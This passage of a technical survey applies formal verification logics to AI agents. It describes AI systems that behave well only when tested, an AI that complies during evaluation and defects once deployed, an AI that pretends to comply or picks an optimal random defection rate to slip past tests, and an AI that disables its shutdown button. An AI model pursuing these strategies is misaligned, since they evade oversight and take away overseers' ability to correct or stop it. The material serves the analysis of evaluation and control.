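not (sameAsked until (sameAsked and not sameReply))
```

Replies may now differ only once the messages have differed, which makes the requirement a 2-safety property. A checker can again use self-composition, applying ordinary LTL checking to a pair of copies of the agent. If the agent is a state machine with 1,000 states, the pair has a million.

Both formulas fail for an agent that chooses its wording at random, even if it never looks at the notes. A weaker requirement allows for this:

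```
for all runs s, for all runs t, there is a run u:
  always (notes[u] = notes[s] and
          asked[u] = asked[t] and reply[u] = reply[t])
```

Any conversation a customer sees could then also have happened with any other notes. This requirement isn't a k-safety property for any k, because it is violated when a required run u doesn't exist, and no finite collection of logs can show that a run is impossible.

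It is also harder to check. The checker has to build an automaton that accepts the pairs s and t with a suitable u, and then build the opposite automaton to search for a pair without one. The opposite of an automaton with n states can need 2ⁿ states or more, and every further change between "for all" and "there is" requires another such step. For a fixed formula and a state machine with n states, the worst case is:

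| Changes between "for all" and "there is" | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| none | proportional to the logarithm of n |
| one | polynomial in n |
| two | exponential in n |
| three | doubly exponential in n |

Checking stays decidable throughout for finite state machines, but few practical problems could survive even the second change in the worst case.

### Training agents on HyperLTL objectives

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL formulas as goals for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a reward. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. The firefighter must reach every fire, the medic must reach every victim, and the two must stay within two cells of each other. The medic also must not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire, which for a fire in cell i is written `(not i[medic]) until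 i[firefighter]`. The whole formula begins "for all runs of the firefighter, there is a run of the medic".

HypRL replaces "there is a run of the medic" with a function that chooses the medic's moves in response to the firefighter's. It gives each pair of runs a robustness value, computed with minimums and maximums as in STL. A standard learning program then uses this value as its reward.

On a 3 × 3 grid, the medic took an average of 144 steps to reach the victims, compared with 787 when the same learning program used a handwritten reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, it took about 8,058 steps, and with the handwritten reward it never completed the rescue within 10,000 steps.

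In another test, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with a plain learning program and with a shield, which blocks unsafe moves much as a monitor blocks tool calls:

| Map | Plain: steps, collisions | Shield: steps, collisions | HypRL: steps, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0, 0.19 | 17.4, 0 | 7.6, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5, 0.28 | 75.2, 0 | 11.9, 0.53 |
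| SUNY | 12.0, 0.01 | 11.5, 0 | 12.5, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3, 0.20 | 33.5, 0 | 23.2, 0 |

HypRL was usually the fastest, but on two maps its agents collided more often than the plain agents did, even though the formula forbids all collisions. Training on a formula makes the desired behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

In HypRL, "for all runs" also covers fewer runs than in HyperLTL. HypRL trains the firefighter as well, and the formula covers only the runs that the trained firefighter produces. If it covered every run the firefighter could take, it would be false, because a firefighter who stands still never reaches a fire.

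### "The model behaves the same when tested as when deployed"

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in real use as it does in tests. This is noninterference again, with the fact of being tested as the secret:

```
for all runs s, for all runs t:
  if   tested[s] and deployed[t] and
       always (task[s] = task[t])
  then always (action[s] = action[t])
```

Whoever writes the formula has to decide what `task` includes. If it covers everything the model receives, any model whose output depends only on its input will pass, including one that behaves well only when the prompt looks like a test. So `task` has to exclude cues that give a test away, such as an unusually tidy file system or a customer with an implausible name. But some differences between runs justify different behavior. For example, an agent might reasonably delete files in a sandbox that it would keep on a customer's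 computer.

Language models also generate text by random sampling, so the same model can give two different answers to the same prompt in the same setting. It would therefore violate the formula even if it did not react to tests. Replacing "for all runs t" with "there is a run t" makes the requirement too weak. A model that leaks data in one test out of a million and in half of its real conversations could pass, because it can leak or not leak in either setting.

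The important quantity is the probability of each kind of behaviour. A specification could require, for example, that the probability of a leak differ by at most one percentage point between tests and real use. A single pair of runs cannot show whether a system meets this requirement. If a model leaks in about 5% of runs, observing 1,000 runs in each setting gives the difference only to within about two percentage points either way, at 95% confidence.

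Pairing a real run with a test run is harder than pairing loan applications, where changing one field creates the second applicant. A real conversation happens only once, and replaying it produces another test, with simulated tools and a simulated customer. If the agent acts differently in the replay, the tools and the customer have to respond differently too. Some tests also have no real counterpart because nobody would encounter the situation outside a test.

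### A measured difference

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluation differential as a model's average score in test-like settings minus its average score in settings that resemble real use. The score can measure any behaviour, such as how often the model deceives someone.

They prove that a score pooled over both settings can't reveal this difference. Suppose one model always deceives in tests and never in real use, and another deceives half the time in both. If half the runs come from each setting, both models have a pooled rate of 50%, but their differentials are 1 and 0.

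The direction of the difference matters for safety claims. In a hypothetical example, a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the real rate) is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. A claim that the model *can* do something still holds, since one test run in which the model does it proves it.

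A differential of 0 is a much weaker condition than equal behaviour. A model could be more deceptive in tests on half of the tasks and less deceptive in tests on the other half, so that the differences cancel in the average. Comparing behaviour on each task separately helps with this.

To estimate the differential, an auditor has to build realistic versions of the test tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking whether people can tell the unlabeled versions apart, though the model may still notice a difference that people miss. They also recommend trying several versions of real use, and leaving the differential undetermined when no defensible version exists.

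### Information about the setting

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, asks how much a conversation reveals about whether it is a test. A model that receives no information about this can't react to it. The main theorem bounds the gap between the expected losses in the two settings:

```
gap ≤ B × √(2 × I)
```

B is the largest possible loss, and I is the mutual information between the conversation and the setting. If tests and real use are equally common, I ranges from 0, when the conversation contains no information about the setting, to about 0.69, when it identifies the setting with certainty.

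The bound guarantees a small gap only when the model can hardly tell which setting it is in. Suppose a leak counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, and the model guesses the setting from a single cue. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the model must guess correctly no more than 50.5% of the time. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, the bound allows a gap of up to 62 points, though the actual gap could be 0.

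The theorem's bound also holds only if the same action counts as equally bad in a sandbox and in real use, an assumption that the theorem's statement leaves out. Santos-Grueiro lets the loss depend on the setting as well as the action, so an agent that always deletes a database might cause no loss in a sandbox and the maximum loss in real use, even if it has no information about which it is in.

Santos-Grueiro also trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to hide the setting from a small program that tried to detect it from their internal values. In three artificial cases, such as a model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year, this training reduced the bad behaviour without measurably harming useful work. But the program's accuracy did not reliably show whether a model would misbehave. In one case it fell to chance while the model was still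 misbehaving, and in the insecure-code case the behaviour stopped although the program could still identify the setting.

### How often models suspect a test

Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening.

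Anthropic has also looked in a model's internal values for signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations. The difference is better evidence that a model distinguishes tests from real use, but it doesn't measure whether the model acts differently.

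Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closer to that. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. The work compared two kinds of test, so the rate of covert behaviour in real use remains unknown.

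## What evaluator and AI can each force in a testing game

The evaluation differential describes how a model behaves in tests and in real use. A developer also needs to know what could happen if an AI chose its behaviour with the test in mind. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) treat this as a game in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI, which either complies or defects, for example by writing code with a security hole. The evaluator then decides whether to deploy a second copy, which can again comply or defect.

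The AI doesn't need intentions for the game to apply. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also cite digital organisms that evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those where researchers checked for fast replication.

### The game as a state machine

| State | Who moves | Moves |
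|---|---|---|
| `testing` | AI | comply → `passed`; defect → `failed` |
| `passed` | evaluator | deploy → `live`; shelve → `wasted` |
| `failed` | evaluator | deploy → `live`; shelve → `stopped` |
| `live` | AI | comply → `useful`; defect → `harm` |
| `useful`, `harm`, `wasted`, `stopped` | nobody | the run stays there |

The state `wasted` means that the evaluator has shelved an AI that passed.

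Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced ATL for machines like this. In general, every player picks a move in every state, and the combination determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move for every possible history. ATL's new operator names a group of players, and `<<evaluator>>` means "the evaluator can ensure". The first requirement is then:

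```
<<evaluator>> always not harm
```

This is true if the evaluator has a strategy under which no run reaches `harm`, whatever the AI does. It is true in this game, because the evaluator can shelve every AI. But a test that leads to no deployments is pointless, so a more useful requirement is:

```
<<evaluator>> always (not harm and not wasted)
```

A checker can evaluate this by elimination. It starts by removing the states that violate the condition, and then repeatedly removes any state from which the evaluator can't keep the run among the remaining states:

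| Round | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `harm`, `wasted` | they violate the condition |
| 1 | `live` | the AI can move to `harm` |
| 2 | `passed` | both of the evaluator's moves lead to removed states |
| 3 | `testing` | the AI can move to `passed` |

The game starts in `testing`, so the requirement is false. When players take turns, either a group can force its goal or the other players can prevent it. The AI can therefore force a run into `harm` or `wasted` by complying in the test and defecting if deployed. When players move at the same time, sometimes neither side can force the outcome it wants, as in rock-paper-scissors.

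### An AI that can't tell the test from deployment

So far the AI could tell which state it was in. If it can't, any fixed strategy without randomness has to make the same move in `testing` and `live`. The machine can represent this by letting the AI choose once and having the second copy repeat the first copy's move. Deploying from `passed` then leads straight to `useful`, and deploying from `failed` leads straight to `harm`. The evaluator can now avoid both bad outcomes by deploying exactly the AIs that pass:

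| Requirement | AI can tell | AI can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can ensure that no harm occurs | true | true |
| The evaluator can ensure that no harm occurs and no passing AI is wasted | false | true |
| If the evaluator always deploys an AI that passes and shelves one that fails, the AI can ensure harm | true | false |

The machine has to be changed. Declaring that the AI can't distinguish `testing` from `live` wouldn't be enough, because ATL lets players outside the group make any move, including moves that would require information they lack.

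The favourable verdicts in the last column also depend on the AI's strategy being fixed. An AI that defects at random might pass the test by luck and do harm later. If deployment sometimes contains a clue that never appears in tests, and the AI defects only when it sees that clue, the evaluator can no longer rule out both harm and waste. The AI can't force either outcome, since the clue may not appear.

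### Always being able to shut down

The second requirement, "a human can always bring about shutdown", uses the operator inside another formula:

```
<<>> always <<human>> next off
```

The empty group `<<>>` means "on every run, whatever anyone does". The formula therefore holds if, at every point of every run, the human can make sure the system is off at the next step. If "eventually" replaced "next", a shutdown a year later would also satisfy the formula.

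Suppose a deployed AI is running and both parties move at once:

| | Human waits | Human presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| AI works | still running | off |
| AI disables the button | locked | off |

Once the system is locked, the button has no effect. The human can force a shutdown at the first step, so `<<human>> next off` is true there. The full requirement is false, because the human may wait while the AI disables the button. A weaker requirement is that the human can preserve the power to shut the system down:

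```
<<human>> always <<human>> next off
```

This is true only because the human can press the button immediately. A human who wants to use the AI at all has to risk losing control of it.

It also matters who is in the group. `<<human, AI>> next off` requires only that the two can shut the system down together, which could be true of a locked system if the AI can switch itself off. Alur and colleagues found a similar weakness in a specification for a multiprocessor computer, which required only that all the processors could cooperate to give one of them access to memory. Their ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

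### Why LTL can't express these requirements

Changing the testing game so that the AI decides whether to deploy leaves its states and steps the same. The original and changed machines therefore have the same traces and satisfy the same LTL formulas. But the evaluator can prevent harm only in the original machine, so no LTL formula is equivalent to `<<evaluator>> always not harm`. HyperLTL can't express this property either, because whether a machine satisfies a HyperLTL formula depends only on its set of traces.

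The same argument works for shutdown. If the AI holds the button and the human can only disable it, the traces are unchanged, but the human can no longer force a shutdown.

In current work on LLM agents, Dantas and colleagues allow safety properties to be written in CTL and PCTL as well as LTL. CTL can express that some run or every run reaches a shutdown, and PCTL adds probabilities, but neither has an operator for what a particular party can force.

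### Goals that a group must achieve together

In the original game, the evaluator can shelve every AI to ensure that no harm occurs, or deploy every AI to ensure that no passing AI is wasted. No single strategy ensures both, so "can ensure A" and "can ensure B" do not together imply "can ensure A and B".

ATL could express the combined goal because both parts say "always", so they fit under one operator. It can't express every combination, because each temporal operator needs its own group directly in front of it. ATL* removes this restriction and allows any LTL formula after the group. Alur and colleagues give an example that ATL can't express, in which a controller must either see requests stop or keep granting them:

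```
<<controller>> ((eventually always not request)
                or (always eventually grant))
```

### One strategy for two purposes

A good testing rule should be safe against every AI and still let some AI do useful work. ATL* can express each requirement separately, but it can't express that a single rule meets both, because each strategy operator introduces new strategies. For instance, `<<evaluator>> <<AI>> eventually harm` means the same as `<<AI>> eventually harm`, because the evaluator's strategy no longer applies inside the second operator.

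Strategy logic gives strategies names, so a formula can use the same one twice:

```
there is a rule x for the evaluator:
  (for every strategy y of the AI,
     x and y give: always not harm)
  and
  (for some strategy y of the AI,
     x and y give: eventually useful)
```

If the AI can tell the test from deployment, this is false, because any deployed copy might defect, so a safe rule can never deploy anything. If the AI can't tell them apart, "deploy if it passes" meets both conditions.

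### Comparing outcomes and sharing strategies

Strategy logic can combine requirements on several runs but can't compare the runs step by step. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, add such comparisons in a language called HyperATL*S. In their main example, a scheduler grants work to two workers, and work starts one step later if only one of them asks for it. The language can state that the scheduler and both workers can start work sooner than the scheduler and one worker can:

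```
<<scheduler, worker1, worker2>> run s.
  [[scheduler, worker1]] run t.
    (not working[t]) until (working[s] and not working[t])
```

The square brackets mean "whatever strategy this group follows, some run t is possible in which …". A formula of the same form could state that a supervisor with a monitoring tool can stop an agent sooner than a supervisor without one.

The paper has other examples from AI:

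- A team of robots can reach a target as fast with one shared strategy as with separate ones.
- A controller can make a sensitive value follow the same course in two runs, even if the other agents act differently.
- An agent has a "good-enough" strategy, which succeeds on every sequence of inputs for which success is possible at all.

Opponents can also be made to share a strategy, which gives another way to model an AI that can't recognise a test. The AI's two copies are treated as separate players with a shared strategy. They must also choose at the same moment, because a shared strategy can still prescribe different moves after different histories. Both copies therefore commit to a move at the start, while the evaluator commits to a rule such as "deploy if it passes". This rule avoids both harm and waste when the copies share a strategy, but no rule does when they don't.

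Beutner and Finkbeiner tested their checker, HyMASMC, on 12 existing models, using 20 random formulas of each of five kinds. It finished every formula on 11 of the models in under a minute. The twelfth, with about 15,000 states, was too large. Many of the random formulas didn't express realistic requirements, so the experiment mainly measures speed.

### Strategies that people can carry out

A strategy in ATL may be far too complicated for a person to follow. NatATL considers only short lists of rules, which the player reads from the top until one applies. A good strategy against an AI that can't recognise tests is:

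```
1. if passed, deploy
2. otherwise, shelve
```

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy's complexity as the total size of its conditions. If each condition above counts as one symbol, the evaluator can avoid harm and waste with a strategy of complexity 2. Complexity 1 is not enough, because it permits only "always deploy" or "always shelve".

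The usual method for checking NatATL tries every strategy within the limit k. With ten symbols for conditions, five possible moves and k = 3, Aruta and colleagues' formula gives about 125 billion candidates. They instead have a language model propose a strategy and a checker test it. With the open model Qwen3-32B, this gave the right outcome for 92% of their test problems. A strategy that passes the check works, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

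### What checking costs

These costs assume a machine with finitely many states and players who always know the current state:

| Language | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| ATL | proportional to the number of steps in the machine times the length of the formula |
| ATL* | doubly exponential |
| NatATL, with a fixed k and strategies that use only the current state | polynomial |
| HyperATL*S, with n nested group operators | exponential, 2n times over |
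| Strategy logic | no fixed number of exponentials is enough |

Checking ATL takes little computation relative to the number of states, but that number usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty true-or-false variables give about a million states. Checking ATL* takes a lot of computation because the checker has to build an automaton for the LTL part.

### Players who can't see everything

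Assuming full information can also give the wrong answer. Kovařík and colleagues consider a third move, "pretend", which harms the evaluator but looks like compliance. If we add this move to the game in which the AI can't recognise tests, then according to ATL the evaluator can still avoid both harm and waste, by deploying AIs that comply and shelving those that pretend. A real evaluator can't do this because it can't tell the two apart.

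The fix is to allow only strategies that make the same move in situations the player can't tell apart. The evaluator must then deploy both kinds of AI or neither, so the requirement is false, as it should be.

With this repair, checking can become undecidable when a group of at least two players see different things, remember everything they have seen and have to act together. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building a game that imitates a computer program. The group can achieve its goal if and only if the program never halts. Roughly, such games work like questioning two witnesses in separate rooms, whose accounts of the program's run can agree only if both are true.

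Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- The group has only one member, such as a single evaluator.
- Strategies depend only on what a player currently sees, so there are finitely many to try.
- The players form a hierarchy in which each one sees everything that the next one sees. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, cover this case.

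When one of two overseers reads only an agent's messages and the other reads only its tool calls, neither the first case nor the last applies.

### Experiments with an ATL* checker

*ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for all of ATL*, on both finite and infinite runs. Finite runs are much easier to check. For a simple counting system with more than three million states, checking finite runs took less than an hour and a half.

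Longer formulas became impractical to check sooner than larger systems did. On a system with only about 1,000 states, the researchers checked whether two agents could bring about a list of events in order. The finite version worked with 18 events, but with 19, every program for building the automaton ran out of resources.

They also compared the infinite version with an older checker, MCMAS-SL[1G], on processes that compete for a shared resource:

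| Processes | States | ATL*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 16.9 hours |

As printed, the formula requires that each process can ensure by itself that it doesn't wait forever, which it can do by giving up. Beutner and Finkbeiner use the same benchmark and a formula that looks almost identical, but they put the scheduler in the group, which makes the scheduler responsible for keeping every process from waiting forever.

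The most realistic experiment has an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. The defenders share a budget, and each defensive action costs something. The checker looked for the smallest budget with which the defenders can ensure this over ten steps:

```
<<defender1, defender2>> eventually always not compromised
```

The answer was 10, 12 or 14, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity. But on a finite run, "eventually always" only means "true at the last step", so an attacker who steals data at step 5 and loses access by step 10 would not violate the formula unless the predicate `compromised` also covers past breaches.

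The defenders should also have partial information. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli avoid the undecidable problem by limiting which actions a defender may take at each level of suspicion. Within those limits, the defenders still know the attacker's position fully when they choose an action. Real defenders know less, so they may need a larger budget.

### Aircraft with neural networks

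All these machines have finitely many states, but an encounter between two aircraft involves distances and speeds, which are real numbers. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) extends ATL to agents that perceive their surroundings through a ReLU network and choose actions by ordinary rules.

Without a limit on the number of steps, checking such systems is undecidable. This also follows from Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem about neural controllers, because a control loop is a game in which no player has a choice. Akintunde and colleagues therefore define a bounded language, bATL*. Its basic formulas express that a group can bring something about at a fixed step k. Formulas can be nested and joined with "and" and "or", which is enough to express "until" with a deadline. The language has no unbounded "always" or "eventually".

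Checking bATL* is decidable but can require a lot of computation. The problem is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound in the paper is coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be verified in exponential time. The checker translates the networks, the motion and the players' choices into linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

Their example uses the advisory system for climbing and descending from ARCH-COMP, but with two pilots, each with their own advisory system, who choose their accelerations instead of following a fixed rule. One requirement is:

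```
<<own pilot>> at step k: safe
```

"Safe" means that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The formula covers only step k, not the steps before it. That suits this experiment, because the aircraft start within 100 feet of each other and would violate "always safe" immediately.

Each pilot had two options per step, so the number of possible futures quadrupled with each one-second step and reached 1,024 after five. When the other aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet above, the faster of two encodings settled every requirement up to five steps in under ten seconds. When it started about 10 feet above or 30 feet below, neither encoding could settle the four-step requirements within an hour.

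Akintunde and colleagues' definition also lets the choice of action depend on the exact state of both aircraft, including facts that the pilot can't observe. A "yes" answer therefore shows that a good acceleration exists in each situation, but the pilot may not have enough information to pick it.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, study systems of this kind with any number of agents.

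## Agents with goals of their own, payoffs and probability

In the testing game, deploying only after a pass prevents all harm if the AI has a fixed plan and can't tell the test from deployment. An AI that acts at random can sometimes pass the test and then cause harm. Suppose each copy defects with probability p, independently of the other. Harm requires the first copy to comply and the second to defect, which has probability p × (1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

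ATL can't express that limit. The ATL formula for "the evaluator can ensure that there is neither harm nor waste" is false, because harm is possible. It is still false even if the AI has to pass 1,000 tests, although the risk in a single use is then below 0.04%.

### Probability operators

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) attaches a probability threshold to a condition on runs. For example, `P≤0.25 [eventually harm]` is true in a state if the probability of reaching `harm` from that state is at most 0.25. The brackets may contain "next", "until" or "until" with a limit on the number of steps, and the threshold may be a lower or an upper bound.

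PCTL can check the testing game once someone has fixed p. If the AI chooses p, the formula also has to say who controls what. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) describes rPATL, which combines ATL's group operator with probabilities:

```
<<evaluator>> P≤0.25 [eventually (harm or wasted)]
```

This means that the evaluator has a strategy that keeps the probability of harm or waste to at most 0.25, whatever the AI does.

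The machine again has to prevent the AI from using information the AI lacks. One way is to have the AI pick p at the start from a list such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The machine then makes the random choice in both stages, which makes the formula true.

rPATL also has an operator R for expected totals, and the choice between P and R can matter a great deal. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and, if no test catches it, 10,000 real uses. The best p for the AI depends on what it is trying to maximise:

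| Tests and uses | What the AI maximises | Best p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test, 1 use | chance of harm | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1,000 tests, 1 use | chance of harm | about 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 tests, 10,000 uses | expected number of security holes | about 0.001 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 tests, 10,000 uses | chance of at least one security hole | about 0.00024 | 72% |

In the third row, the AI has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and then writes ten security holes on average. The last row shows that 1,000 tests give little protection against a single security hole somewhere in 10,000 uses.

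These are worst cases for a given aim, and an AI with milder preferences may do no harm. In the earlier case of one test and one use, suppose the AI values defecting after deployment at 1, complying after deployment at 1/2, and not being deployed at 0. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) × (p + (1 − p)/2) = (1 − p²)/2. This is highest when p = 0, so this AI never defects.

### Requirements that hold when agents act rationally

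*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) explains that in rational verification, a system has to meet its requirement only in runs where the other agents act rationally in pursuit of their own objectives. Acting rationally usually means that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

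Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, give each agent an LTL goal, which it either achieves or doesn't. They then ask two questions about an LTL requirement:

- **E-Nash:** does the requirement hold in some Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does it hold in every Nash equilibrium?

Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow doorway. At each step, a robot that hasn't yet tried to cross either waits or goes. A robot that goes alone gets through. If both go at once, they crash and neither ever gets through. Each robot's goal is to get through eventually.

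| Requirement | Every run | Some equilibrium | Every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots never crash | false | true | true |
| Both robots get through | false | true | true |
| Robot 1 gets through first | false | true | false |

No equilibrium contains a crash, because each robot can always find a plan that gets it through when the other's plan is fixed. If robot 2 is about to wait, robot 1 can go now. If robot 2 is about to go, robot 1 can wait and go at the next step. Robot 2 can do the same, so an outcome in which either robot fails to get through isn't an equilibrium.

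If robot 2's goal is instead to keep robot 1 from getting through, there is no equilibrium. Robot 2 can answer any fixed plan of robot 1 by timing its move to cause a crash, and robot 1 can answer any fixed plan of robot 2 by going at another time, so one of them always has a reason to change its plan. A-Nash is then true of every requirement, including "the robots crash", because there is no equilibrium that violates it. Anyone who gets a "yes" to A-Nash should also check that an equilibrium exists.

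Random choices nearly restore a Nash equilibrium. If robot 1 goes with a probability of 1% at each step, robot 2 can cause a crash with a probability of at most 1%. If robot 2 waits, neither robot can gain more than one percentage point by changing its strategy. These strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

### What EVE takes as input

EVE is Gutierrez and colleagues' tool for both questions. Its input describes each agent as a module in a language called SRML. With words for some of the symbols, robot 1 could look like this:

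```
module robot1 controls go1, done1
init
  :: true ~> go1' := false; done1' := false
update
  :: not go1 and not done1 ~> go1' := true
  :: not go1 and not done1 ~> go1' := false
  :: go1 ~> go1' := false; done1' := true
goal
  eventually (go1 and not go2)
```

Each line gives a condition and an update that the agent may choose when the condition holds. The first two update lines have the same condition, so the robot can choose between going and waiting. The user also supplies the requirement to check, such as `always not (go1 and go2)`.

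EVE considers every set of agents that might miss their goals, the "losers". For each loser, it finds the states from which the other agents together can keep that loser from its goal. It removes all other states, along with any step at which a loser could escape, and then searches for a run that meets the remaining agents' goals. A loser that leaves this run gains nothing, because the other agents then act together to keep it from its goal.

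Such a punishment may prevent the other agents from achieving their own goals, so the threat may not be credible. Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible beginning of a run.

Even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time. The complexity comes mainly from turning the goals into automata. With more than two players and imperfect information, the problem is undecidable. Simpler goals reduce the complexity. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) proves that E-Nash is PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary LTL checking, when each agent maximises a long-run average and only the requirement is in LTL.

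In Gutierrez and colleagues' experiments, EVE solved E-Nash for two robots on a 7 × 7 grid in 49 seconds on average. It took about 11 minutes for six servers that exchange updates and didn't finish within two hours for seven.

### What PRISM-games takes as input

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a checker for games that involve chance. Its input language also uses modules with conditions and updates, but an update can have several outcomes with given probabilities, and variables can take any finite number of values. States and steps can have rewards that measure, for example, fuel used or time spent.

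Besides formulas like the one for the evaluator, PRISM-games accepts questions about equilibria:

```
<<robot1 : robot2>> (NE,SW) max=?
  (P[eventually through1] + P[eventually through2])
```

The colon separates players with different goals. `NE` specifies a Nash equilibrium, and `SW` (social welfare) selects one with the largest total payoff. Replacing `=?` with a bound gives a true-or-false formula, but the bound applies to the total payoff. Success probabilities of 1 and 0.8 therefore satisfy a bound of 1.8, even if the designer wanted at least 0.9 for each robot. The formula also has no separate place for a requirement that isn't a player's goal. To check one, the user can export the strategies that PRISM-games finds and verify them separately.

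Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the choice between equilibria with three cars at a junction, where car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car that crosses safely gets 5, a car that yields to another gets −5, and all three get −10 if everyone yields. The payoff for a crash is −100 or −1,000.

| Selection rule | What happens | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | cars 1 and 3 go, car 2 yields | 5, −5, 5 |
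| Smallest difference, separate choices | all three nearly always yield | −9.3, −9.9, −9.3 |
| Smallest difference, shared random signal | half the time cars 1 and 3 go, otherwise car 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row is a correlated equilibrium. The signal works like a traffic light, and no car gains by ignoring it. The middle row shows that requiring only fairness can select an outcome that is bad for everyone.

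### Language models that negotiate

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested language models in bargaining and auctions. They designed a monitor for A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for messages between agents. The monitor checks each message against a list of invariants before the other agent receives it:

| Requirement | Covered by the message rules? |
|---|---|
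| Each offer has the next turn number | yes |
| The deadline never changes | yes |
| Only the auctioneer sees bids before the auction closes | yes |
| A revealed bid matches the bidder's earlier commitment | yes |
| The winner pays the price set by the auction's rules | yes |
| The deal has the largest possible total value | no |
| Neither agent would be better off without a deal | no |
| No bidder could gain by misstating its value | no |

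The monitor can check the first five from the messages. The next two depend on the agents' private values, which the messages needn't reveal. The last compares the auction with others in which a bidder acts differently. The monitor also can't detect manipulative wording in a message that has the correct format.

One of the printed bargaining rules is wrong. Each offer states the share of each good that the sender would keep, and the rule requires the shares in the two agents' latest offers to add up to at most 1. If one agent asks for 70% of a good, the other may then ask for at most 30%, which prevents ordinary haggling. The limit should instead apply to the two shares within a single proposed deal.

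In the bargaining experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the best total. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, with 30 negotiations per condition. These are the average shares of the best total among negotiations that ended in a deal:

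| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

Llama 3.1 did barely better than an even split. With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao mainly claim that the monitor made results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for Llama 4 Scout, and that smaller drop could easily be chance.

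In the auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent can never do better than to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. With each model, the agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, while Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 once.

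Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of truthful bidding doesn't automatically carry over to language models. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Llama 3.1 lost nothing by bidding inexactly. With the other agents bidding 40 and 65, every bid from 75 to 100 wins at a price of 65. Those bids are also part of a Nash equilibrium. A bid of 100 would be a mistake only if a rival bid between 90 and 100.

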